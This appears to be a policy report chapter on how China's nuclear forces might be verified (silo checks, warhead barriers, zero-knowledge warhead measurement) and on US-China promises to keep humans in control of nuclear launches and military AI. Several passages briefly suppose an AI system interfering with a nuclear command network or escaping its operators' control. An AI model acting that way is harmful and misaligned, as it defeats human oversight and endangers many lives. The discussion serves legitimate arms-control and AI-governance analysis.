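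## Forms of verification China might accept for nuclear forces

China objects most strongly to letting inspectors into missile bases and warhead stores. Other forms of verification need no inspectors, and some don't need a treaty. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would reveal | Chinese objection it meets | Objection it leaves |
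|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of missile launches | That a launch is a test | When and where China tests | Fear of exposing the force | Fear of pressure for further steps |
| Declared total of warheads or fissile material | Nothing, until someone can check it | The size of the arsenal, or its upper limit | Fear of revealing locations | The largest arsenals should act first |
| Launcher limit checked by satellite | How many silos, submarines and bombers exist | Little that satellites do not already see | Foreign inspectors on Chinese soil | Unwillingness to accept limits |
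| One-off exhibition | Facts about the item on display | Whatever the host chooses | Each country should decide what to disclose | Few, but it proves little |
| Random checks of empty silos | That most silos declared empty are empty | Where a few empty silos are | Fear of revealing which silos are loaded | Unwillingness to accept limits |
| Barriers outside warhead stores | That nobody has moved warheads past them | Which stores are in use | Foreign access to the stores | Need to arm missiles quickly in a crisis |
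| Measurement of warheads | That an object is a real warhead | Ideally, nothing about its design | Fear of losing design secrets | Foreign access to the most secret sites |

### Launch notices and declared totals

*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021), sets out nine possible agreements, five of which include China. The easiest is a deal among China, Russia and the United States to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of space launches and missile tests. It would cover ballistic missiles that fly farther or higher than 500 kilometres, manoeuvring glide missiles, and tests of missile defences. China's existing agreement with Russia covers only space launches and ballistic missiles with ranges of at least 2,000 kilometres fired towards the other country, and it allows exceptions in "special cases".

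Early-warning satellites can confirm launch notices, which are meant to prevent false alarms. In January 1995 Russian officers feared that a research rocket launched off Norway was an American missile, and their warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes. China could make a similar mistake as it acquires the ability to launch on warning.

Beijing might worry that advance notices would help foreign ships and aircraft get into position to watch its tests. But countries usually publish safety warnings before tests over the ocean, so the notices would add little to what foreign militaries could already learn. Acton and colleagues also expect Beijing to fear that one agreement would lead to pressure for more.

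One proposal for declared totals would start with fissile material instead of warheads. China and the United States would stop producing it for weapons and then exchange confidential figures for their stocks. If China declared 2.9 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, the independent estimate from 2023, that would be enough for about 725 warheads at 4 kilograms each. Washington would learn a rough upper limit on the number of China's plutonium-based warheads, but not where they were. China would get American figures in return, although some Chinese officials and experts privately doubt those Washington has already published.

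Acton and colleagues concede that nobody could fully verify these declarations. They also accept that a halt to fissile material production would suit the United States better than China, because the United States has more than it needs. To balance the deal, they suggest that Washington promise not to test or deploy missile defences in space. In 2021 they thought the United States was unlikely ever to deploy a meaningful one. It now plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, so the promise would matter more to China and be much harder to get.

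### Counting launchers from space

Acton and colleagues also propose a treaty that would set the same limit on launchers and bombers for all three countries. It would cover launchers for ground-based missiles with ranges above 475 kilometres, missile tubes on submarines, and bombers with ranges above 2,000 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional weapons. The idea comes from Zhao. The treaty would offer China an equality that it lacks in warheads, much as the 1997 border agreement set the same ceilings for both sides.

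In October 2021 the three countries were roughly level by this measure. China had about 1,000 launchers and bombers, the United States 986 and Russia at least 800. China has since increased its launchers for intercontinental missiles from about 100 to 475. If its other forces had stayed the same, it would now have nearly 1,400 launchers and bombers. A ceiling just above that figure would let the United States add about 400, while a ceiling near the American figure would require China to give up hundreds.

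China, Russia and the United States could count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite if they agreed not to hide them. They could not reliably count mobile launchers this way, so a treaty would probably need inspections for those. Inspectors would count the launchers at a base but would not see the front ends of the missiles, which inspectors did see under New START.

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) look for ways to verify arms limits without on-site visits. States could paint codes on mobile launchers that would be legible in satellite images, open silo doors when satellites passed over, and display re-entry vehicles so that they could be counted from space. Satellite images could not distinguish a nuclear re-entry vehicle from a decoy, but the count would still give an upper limit on the number of deployed warheads. Morić and Korda designed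 the scheme for the United States and Russia, but think a non-binding version might attract China.

Displaying re-entry vehicles could be riskier for China than for the United States or Russia, because the number on each missile would help Washington plan its missile defences. But China could also use such displays to support its no-first-use pledge. If most of its missiles are still kept without warheads in peacetime, satellite photographs would show this.

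### Proving that a silo is empty

A state can also offer evidence without waiting for a treaty. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this demonstrative verification. The state announces a commitment, publishes the procedure it will use to prove compliance, and then carries out that procedure where anyone can watch. This suits China's view that each country should decide what to reveal.

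Ordinary voluntary displays are weaker evidence, because the host chooses what to show. France invited observers to see it dismantle its plants for making fissile material for weapons, and Patton and Podvig think the visits gave enough assurance. Russia had less success in January 2019, when it showed foreign military attachés a missile that the United States said exceeded the range allowed by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American officials stayed away and argued that a static display could not establish the missile's range.

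Patton and Podvig's procedure for missile silos leaves the choice to chance. In their example, a state with 300 silos promises to load no more than 100 of them:

1. The state publishes a list of all 300 silos. It also draws up a secret list of 200 empty ones.
2. It publishes a hash of each entry on the secret list. A hash is a code that a computer derives from a text. Anyone who later sees the text can check that it produces the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code. The state would have to add a secret random number to each entry, or outsiders could simply try all 300 silo names.
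3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, picks two entries. The state reveals both, and observers check them against the hashes. Picking two gives observers a chance of noticing if the state has listed the same silo twice.
4. A second random choice settles which of the two silos the state must show. The next day it opens the lid for commercial satellites, or broadcasts the opening live.

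The day's notice is meant to be too short for the state to empty a loaded silo. Patton and Podvig estimate that crews would need at least several hours to remove the front section with the warheads and several more to lift out the missile, so the margin is not large. Satellites may also struggle to see the bottom of a deep silo, but Patton and Podvig argue that a lid left open for long enough is itself good evidence that the silo is empty, because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment. That argument may be less convincing for a missile sealed in a canister.

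They suggest that China could use the procedure to show that most of its new silos are empty in peacetime. Wu took part in a workshop on the report in May 2025, though participants did not necessarily endorse the proposals. When the report came out, independent experts thought China had loaded only about 30 silos. If the Pentagon is right that it has now loaded more than 100, China would need a higher limit than the one in the example.

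Cryptography could protect other declarations too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies it to data on warheads, so that a state could commit to a complete list today and reveal individual entries years later, without being able to change them in between.

### How many silos to check

Suppose China declares that 200 of its 320 northern silos are empty, but has loaded 20 of those 200. If inspectors or satellites check 10 of the 200 at random, the chance that all 10 are empty is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191, or 34 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one loaded silo is 66 per cent. Checking 20 raises that chance to 89 per cent.

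| Silos secretly loaded, out of 200 | Chance of catching at least one in 10 checks | In 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 66% | 89% |
| 50 | 95% | 99.8% |

Random checks are thus good at exposing large violations but can easily miss small ones. This is acceptable for most purposes, since five extra missiles would matter much less than fifty.

Patton and Podvig propose one demonstration every six months, so 10 checks would take five years. They think that is enough because large-scale cheating would be so laborious. A state that kept 150 missiles in its silos instead of 100 could remove the extra 50 before each demonstration and put them back afterwards, but that would mean 100 operations every six months, which satellites would probably detect. It could also leave the extra missiles in place, with a one in four chance of exposure at each demonstration.

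China would give up little secrecy by allowing the checks. An attacker who fired two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640. If the checks revealed that 20 silos were empty, the attacker could skip those and would need 600. An attacker who knew which 120 silos were loaded would need only 240. By this measure, checking 20 silos would give up a tenth as much protection as revealing where every missile is.

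An attacker would learn more if the checks continued for years and the missiles stayed where they were. Twenty checks a year could reveal most of China's empty silos within a decade, whereas Patton and Podvig's slower schedule would reveal only 20. China could move missiles between silos and issue a new list, so that an attacker could not rely on the old results.

None of this works for mobile missiles. Satellites have found the silos, so inspectors can choose from a complete list of them, but there is no such list for mobile launchers. If China hid 20 extra launchers in undeclared tunnels, inspectors who visited only declared bases would never find them. To have a chance, they would need the right to search undeclared sites, which China relies on keeping secret.

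Even a declared launcher can drive away before inspectors arrive. China could order its launchers to stay in place during an inspection, but this would make them easy targets. Codes painted on the launchers would help a little, because a satellite photo of a launcher without a valid code would reveal a violation. But the satellite would have to be overhead when the launcher was in the open.

### Showing that warheads stay in storage

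China could offer evidence that its warheads are in storage without letting anyone into the storage sites. Patton and Podvig propose that a state place heavy barriers, such as concrete blocks or shipping containers, in front of the bunkers where it keeps warheads. Radar satellites would take regular images of the barriers. If the barriers had metal reflectors, the satellites might detect shifts of a few millimetres, such as those left when a crew moves a block and puts it back. Patton and Podvig suggest field trials because they found little evidence that anyone has used radar this way.

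The barriers would show that nobody had taken warheads out past them, but not how many were inside or whether the store had another exit. They would give foreign governments some of the reassurance they are losing as China loads its silos. In a crisis, if China moved the barriers to disperse its warheads for safety, Washington might think it was preparing to attack, but leaving them in place would make the warheads easier to destroy.

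Inspecting storage sites that the host says are empty is less sensitive. Acton and colleagues suggest that the United States and Russia each open between two and five such sites, chosen by mutual consent. Inspectors would have 12 hours to look around and could use radiation detectors to check that covered objects contained no nuclear material. China could take part in a similar exchange without revealing any warheads. The inspectors would learn only about the sites they visited, and China could veto any site.

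### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

If a treaty limited all warheads, inspectors could often accept a state's word that a container holds a warhead, because the state would gain nothing by declaring an empty container that counted against its limit. They would need to tell real warheads from dummies when a state dismantled warheads, because it could otherwise destroy dummies, take credit for them and keep the real weapons.

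A good measurement should identify real warheads and fakes correctly and reveal no secrets, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018). Secrecy is the hardest requirement to meet because radiation from a warhead, or passing through it, carries information about its materials and shape. A detector good enough to expose a fake therefore also records details of the design. Fear of such leaks has kept governments from using these measurements in practice for more than fifty years.

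One solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the object, and a sealed computer checks the reading against criteria both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, then shows the inspector only a green or red light. As *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out, the problem then becomes verifying the equipment instead of the warhead. The host must be sure that the computer doesn't secretly store or transmit the reading, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the computer to show green for a dummy warhead.

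Inspectors could also compare each object with a template, a warhead they already know to be real. Matching a template is a stricter test than meeting a few criteria, but inspectors first need a genuine warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking one from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because no country would rely on dummies for its deterrent. This would be difficult in China, which has perhaps 34 deployed warheads, so a missile chosen at random would probably not carry one.

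Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, found a way to compare an object with a template without recording any secrets. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Their version uses bubble detectors, small tubes in which neutrons produce visible bubbles without any electronics:

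1. The host secretly prepares two sets of detectors. Each already contains a "negative" of the template, with more bubbles where the warhead blocks neutrons and fewer where it lets them through.
2. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under test.
3. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, which adds new bubbles to the detectors.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the two objects match, every detector shows roughly the same total, which the two sides agreed beforehand.

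In simulations that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos, the bubbles already in a detector and those added by neutrons from a real warhead totaled 5,000. Suppose 1,800 neutrons would register in a detector behind one part of the real warhead. The host starts that detector with 3,200 bubbles, so it ends with about 5,000. If a dummy lets 2,400 neutrons register there, the total is 5,600. Chance alone typically changes a count of 5,000 by about 70, so an extra 600 would stand out clearly.

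If the host cheated by preparing one set of detectors to match the dummy, the inspector would put that set behind the real warhead half the time, and the totals would be wrong. The host would have a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in a single round, but only a one-in-32 chance over five rounds. An honest host reveals nothing, because the inspector sees only uniform totals. But if the objects differ or are misaligned, the totals will show the differences and may reveal part of the design.

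Laboratory tests have gone well so far. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used bubble detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) ran 20 trials of a different system, which makes images from neutrons the objects emit. They concluded that it raised the alarm often enough to discourage cheating.

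Even if these methods work on real warheads, China would still have to let inspectors and their equipment into a place where it stores or dismantles warheads. Acton and colleagues judged in 2021 that the technology was far from ready for use in a treaty, and that plants for assembling and dismantling warheads would be especially hard to open to inspectors.

### Chinese research on verification

Chinese nuclear scientists are working on the same problem. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) propose using a neural network instead of a template. They work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, which helped develop the country's nuclear weapons. They distrust information barriers because either side could hide a back door in the electronics. They also dislike templates, because the inspector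 can't be sure the template is real, the host can't be sure it won't leak secrets, and each template works for only one warhead design.

In their scheme, neutrons from an outside source cause fission in the object. The resulting neutrons pass through a plastic board with 400 holes to 1,024 bubble detectors. The host plugs 60 per cent of the holes in a secret pattern, which scrambles the image. A neural network, trained on simulated readings, then predicts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. The simulated fakes included a warhead with uranium enriched to 49 per cent instead of 96, and one with 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium missing.

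The network also accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's. Lyu and colleagues see this as a strength, because it suggests that the network's results don't depend on the warhead's design. But a state could hand over plain uranium and keep the warhead. A sealed neural network might also contain a back door, although the two sides would train it together. The researchers have published only simulations, with no error rates. The method also relies on detecting uranium, so it would need more work before it could identify warheads with plutonium cores.

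Their scheme builds on work by Yan Jie, a Chinese researcher who proposed scrambling the neutrons with a plastic wall and wrote a 2015 review of warhead verification with Alexander Glaser. Chinese weapons scientists have also discussed policy with Americans. Sun Xiangli spoke in a session on building confidence between the two countries at a meeting in Beijing in January 2013. Sun was head of arms control research at a centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The agenda published by Pacific Forum CSIS (2013) included questions about each side's concerns over verification and how to address them.

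China has also taken part in UN expert groups on verifying nuclear disarmament, including one that reported in 2023. That group's working definition of verification, which Patton and Podvig quote, covers "adherence to unilateral undertakings" as well as treaties. That definition could include the demonstrations Patton and Podvig propose, although the Chinese government objects to designing verification measures apart from a specific treaty.

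### Can better methods overcome a lack of interest?

Sceptics can reply that Beijing is not looking for a technical way to make verification acceptable. China has declined even a standing agreement with the United States on launch notices, which would reveal almost nothing. *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a South China Morning Post report republished by The Star, notes that China's military leaders and sceptical foreign governments have yet to be persuaded of the neural-network scheme. The Pentagon agency that funded the dialogue at which Sun spoke ended the sessions in March 2020, after Chinese participation had declined and China had refused to join official talks with Russia, according to The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy*.

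Acton and colleagues accept that China is the most sceptical of the three countries and that Washington can't force it to negotiate. But they argue that modest political commitments can make binding agreements easier later. There are precedents for starting without much trust. Until 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified. They checked compliance mainly with satellites and other national technical means. China and the Soviet Union began talks on border forces 20 years after their troops had fought there, and China accepted inspections eight years after the talks began.

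The United States could easily take a first step. It has 450 missile silos but keeps missiles in only 400 of them, and Patton and Podvig suggest trying their procedure on one of the empty 50. The United States could show that the method works and then invite China to try it. The exchange would be unequal, because the United States already publishes much more about its silos than China does. China would probably want something else in return, such as limits on missile defence.

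An agreement to notify other countries of missile launches is the most likely first step, because it would reduce the risk to China of a launch being mistaken for an attack and would reveal very little about its forces. Random checks of missile silos would be more valuable to the United States, but China would benefit only if most of its silos were empty and it wanted other countries to believe that. As China loads missiles into more silos, it has less reason to agree to checks.

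## Promises of human control over nuclear launch decisions

China and the United States have made one joint promise about AI and nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An American official told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a White House transcript.

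The promise is a single sentence in an account of a meeting, not a treaty, and it has no provision for verification. Like China's no-first-use pledge, it is a declaration of intent, the kind of commitment Beijing prefers. This one followed an American request in May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to match American, British and French declarations that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

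### What the Lima sentence covers

The two leaders did not define human control, so it is unclear whether the term covers launches ordered in advance. A president could order, for example, that missiles launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions at home and the capital stops responding. A human would have made that decision, perhaps months earlier, but a machine would determine when the missiles launched.

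The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system of this kind in the early 1980s. The system it built, Perimeter, left the last step to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they lost contact with the leadership and sensors had detected nuclear explosions, they could send the launch order themselves. Perimeter would probably satisfy the Lima wording, although the officers in control would have had little information except what their instruments showed.

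Human control can also be stronger or weaker. An officer who must start each launch has more control than one who has thirty seconds to veto a launch that a computer has begun.

Western governments had earlier made a broader commitment. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" extends the promise to early warning and to the options that staff present to a leader. France and Britain use similar words. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so Xi agreed to less than Washington had already promised on its own.

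The sentence also doesn't cover AI attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario that worries American and Chinese specialists who hold regular talks. In it, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and the government that owns the network has minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. Both governments could keep the Lima promise in this scenario, because no machine would have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

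### From Lima to Shenzhen

China has joined some international statements on military AI and declined to join others. It joined a general call to action at the first summit on the subject, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document that included human control over nuclear use, but China did not. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower sentence in Lima. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, instead presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI.

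In the November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office writes that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. It adds that China will not take part in an AI arms race. This passage on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons, and AI is also absent from the passage on nuclear command. The latter describes a "highly centralized" system in which units strictly follow the Central Military Commission's orders. It also describes improvements in early warning, command and control, and rapid response, all areas where a military might want to use AI.

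A few days later, on 1 December 2025, China had a chance to support a more detailed commitment, the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that AI in these systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons. They also cited the Lima statement with approval and asked other countries to issue similar ones.

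The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it, according to the United Nations record. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

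China may have abstained because the resolution went further than the Lima sentence and asked governments to publish doctrine, which China thinks each country should decide for itself. Abstaining also let it avoid opposing the many non-nuclear countries that supported the text. The US vote against is harder to reconcile with earlier US policy, though a government can accept a UN resolution's principle and still oppose the resolution for other reasons.

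After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes the Chinese account as saying that "AI must be kept under human control" and thinks this echoes the Lima sentence. But the line is about AI in general, so it is broader and vaguer than the one from Lima.

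The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If his account is accurate, the new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons. But a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not say which actions count as major.

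China's published account does not confirm this understanding. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The declaration that Xi, Trump and Putin issued the same day covers nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

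| Promise | What humans must control | Does it cover AI in nuclear warning? | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western formula, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes | Has not adopted it |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Agreed |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear | Its own policy |
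| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | Abstained |
| Shenzhen, in Xinhua's account | AI in general | Unclear | Its own statement |
| Shenzhen, in Bessent's account | Major military actions | Probably not | Has not confirmed it |

### Why an inspection would not settle it

Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but the images don't show what a computer in a command post is doing. Building a missile field takes months or years, while an engineer can install new software in minutes.

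Inspectors could in principle check a program during a visit by comparing a hash of the software on the machine with a hash of the approved software that the host had declared in advance. A match would show that this computer was running the approved program that day. But the host could load a different program after the inspectors left, or keep one on a computer they never saw. If the program contained a neural network, even a complete copy might not be enough, because engineers cannot reliably predict from the network's internal numbers how it will behave in untested situations.

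A thorough inspection would have to trace a launch order from the sensors through the command posts to the missile crews, because software could replace a human at any step. Inspectors would learn where the backup command posts are, how crews recognise a genuine order and which communication links would fail first. An enemy with that knowledge could try to block an order to retaliate, or forge one.

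Managed access would not help much. Inspectors can count re-entry vehicles under covers because they only need to count the shapes, but a host that covers a computer or withholds its code hides what they came to examine.

The United States and Russia would also refuse an inspection of their nuclear command systems. Under New START they let each other's inspectors look at missiles, but not at the networks that carry launch orders. China's refusal to open its command system would therefore be weak evidence of its attitude to arms control in general.

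### How AI can shape a decision that a human makes

A human can make the final launch decision and still depend on software for nearly all the information behind it. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An officer working with an AI system might find it harder to disagree, especially if the system had been right for years and gave a plausible explanation.

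Even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack on each day of a severe crisis is one in 1,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the days without one. Over 100,000 such days, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. A leader who had heard that the system was 99 per cent accurate might take an alarm to mean that an attack was almost certain.

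A second system of the same quality, with independent errors, would make warnings much more reliable. If both systems raised the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 91 per cent. This is why militaries like to confirm a satellite warning with radar. But if one AI program interprets the data from both, it may misread both in the same way, which would remove much of the benefit.

China acknowledged this wider danger in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, warning that military AI could contribute to strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. The danger grows if China moves to launching on warning, because its leaders could no longer wait for evidence of explosions on the ground and would have to rely on the sensors and whatever software interprets them.

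### What the two governments could still do

Lonergan argues that the AI dialogue and incident channel are better understood as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they are voluntary and include no verification or enforcement. Several more such measures would be possible without inspectors.

**Shared definitions.** The two governments could agree on what counts as human control and when a launch decision begins. China's State Council Information Office says China took the lead in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms with the other four members of the P5 process. A third edition could define human control while revealing almost nothing about any country's forces. It would suit China's preference for declared intentions and make a broken promise easier to recognise if evidence ever came out. But diplomats can spend years on a glossary while their militaries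 install the systems it describes.

In exchanges on doctrine and testing, officers could explain who checks an AI warning before it reaches the leadership, and whether crews train with deliberately wrong outputs so that they learn to question the system. They would have to leave out error rates and the conditions under which a system fails, because an enemy could use that information to deceive it. Perry World House points out that AI's commercial origins make such exchanges easier than they sound. Companies and standards bodies have already published some of their testing practices, so governments could refer to those without describing secret programmes. Perry World House also argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years.

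China already calls for quality control and risk response in military AI, so it could hardly object to talks on the subject. It might have more trouble sending informed negotiators. If Zhao is right that the army keeps nuclear information from civilian experts, Chinese diplomats may know little about the software their country's missile force uses.

The two countries could agree on **a list of functions barred to AI**, each promising that no AI system will authorise a launch, send a launch order, raise the alert level of nuclear forces or change their targets. This would be clearer than the Lima sentence but would still be a declaration of intent. Any item a country refused would also reveal something about its plans. If China agreed to every item except the one on alert levels, American analysts would suspect that it was automating alerts. Governments could reduce this problem by starting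 with the few functions that nobody wants to hand over to AI. China's abstention and the American vote on the UN resolution suggest that both countries would be wary of a longer list.

**Incident notification.** The United States and China could use the channel announced in September to warn each other that an AI system had malfunctioned or escaped its operators' control. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They have not publicly defined what counts as an incident or said whether the channel covers nuclear systems. A government that sent a warning would reveal a weakness, but only after something had gone wrong, when staying silent might be more dangerous.

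China agreed to the channel, so it presumably sees some value in it, but it is less certain that anyone would answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could also abuse the notices by deliberately attacking a command network and then blaming a runaway AI system. The victim would have minutes to decide whether to believe it.

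Tamper-evident logs could make claims of human control easier to check afterwards. The system would add an entry each time software raised a warning or an officer approved or rejected its advice. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so nobody could alter an old entry without changing every later hash. The state would publish the latest hash at the same time every day, whether or not anything had happened, so that the timing revealed nothing. After an incident, it could disclose the relevant entries, and the other side could confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

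The published hashes would reveal nothing by themselves, and the state would choose which records to open and when. That fits China's view of voluntary transparency, although nobody appears to have proposed the scheme to Beijing. A state could still record false entries or run a second system with no log, so the records would be most useful to a government that was telling the truth and wanted to prove it.

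Storing warheads apart from missiles also provides physical evidence of human control. As long as China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, soldiers have to take them out of depots and mount them on missiles before a person or software can fire them. The barriers that Patton and Podvig propose for warhead stores would help to show from space that the warheads are still there.

### Useful promise or false comfort

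Supporters of the Lima promise can point out that both leaders would want to keep it anyway. A Chinese leader who has removed several of his own top generals is unlikely to give control of his most dangerous weapons to a program that other generals installed. China's leaders also put political control first when they stored warheads separately from missiles. American presidents have kept sole authority over nuclear use since the 1940s and have shown no wish to share it with a machine.

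A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is easier to believe than a promise of no first use. A country at war might see a large advantage in striking first, but it would gain much less from letting software decide whether to launch. An automatic system would help mainly if an attack killed the leaders before they could give an order, and a government could prepare for that by giving officers in a bunker the authority to launch.

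A promise that both sides would keep anyway may not change what they do, but it can still be useful in other ways. The UN resolution cites it as a model for other nuclear powers, and an officer in either country who opposes automating part of the launch process can now quote his own president. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) notes that the specialists' proposals build on the promise.

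Critics worry that the promise covers the least likely danger. Perry World House observes that governments find autonomous launch relatively easy to disavow but have not formally renounced it. Leaders may think they have dealt with AI and nuclear weapons when they have dealt only with the final step in the launch process. A president could keep the promise of human control and still approve a retaliatory strike because a faulty system showed incoming missiles.

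The reasons for keeping the promise could also weaken. If China came to fear that an American strike would kill its leaders and cut their communications within minutes, it would have more reason to automate parts of its response, and the United States would probably not find out if it did. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on the UN's efforts. Both would also affect a bilateral promise.

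The critics are right about where the danger lies, but that is a better reason to extend the promise than to dismiss it. Both governments probably keep it in its narrow sense today, which requires almost no sacrifice from either. The easiest improvement would be to add the word "informing", as Britain and France do, so that the promise also covered AI in early warning and in the preparation of options. China would not have to disclose any warheads, locations or code, so the need to hide a smaller force would not explain a refusal. Washington would first have to show that it still stands by the existing formula, because it has not repeated the wording in its published understandings with Xi and it voted against the UN text that endorsed the idea.

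## Limits on AI models and computing power

China and the United States have agreed to talk about the risks of advanced AI, but they are not negotiating limits on it. When people in the American technology industry called for slower development in September 2026, Trump and Xi both rebuffed them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). No government has therefore asked China to admit inspectors to its data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. China's nuclear record gives some indication of how China would respond to such a request, but data centres differ from missile bases in ways that greatly affect inspection.

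### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round of talks before Joe Biden left office.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Economic officials run it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the incident alert system there, but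 that the talks did not cover American export controls on AI chips.

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington a few days later. Their governments' accounts differ even on what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, uses "AI" throughout.

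The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether a separate session took place. Trump and Xi may return to the subject in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Ng expects them to meet (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

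Specialists in both countries have suggested what the talks should cover. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), proposes that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk and set rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. These rules would be stricter than the voluntary openness China prefers for nuclear weapons, but the commentary does not commit Chinese negotiators. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

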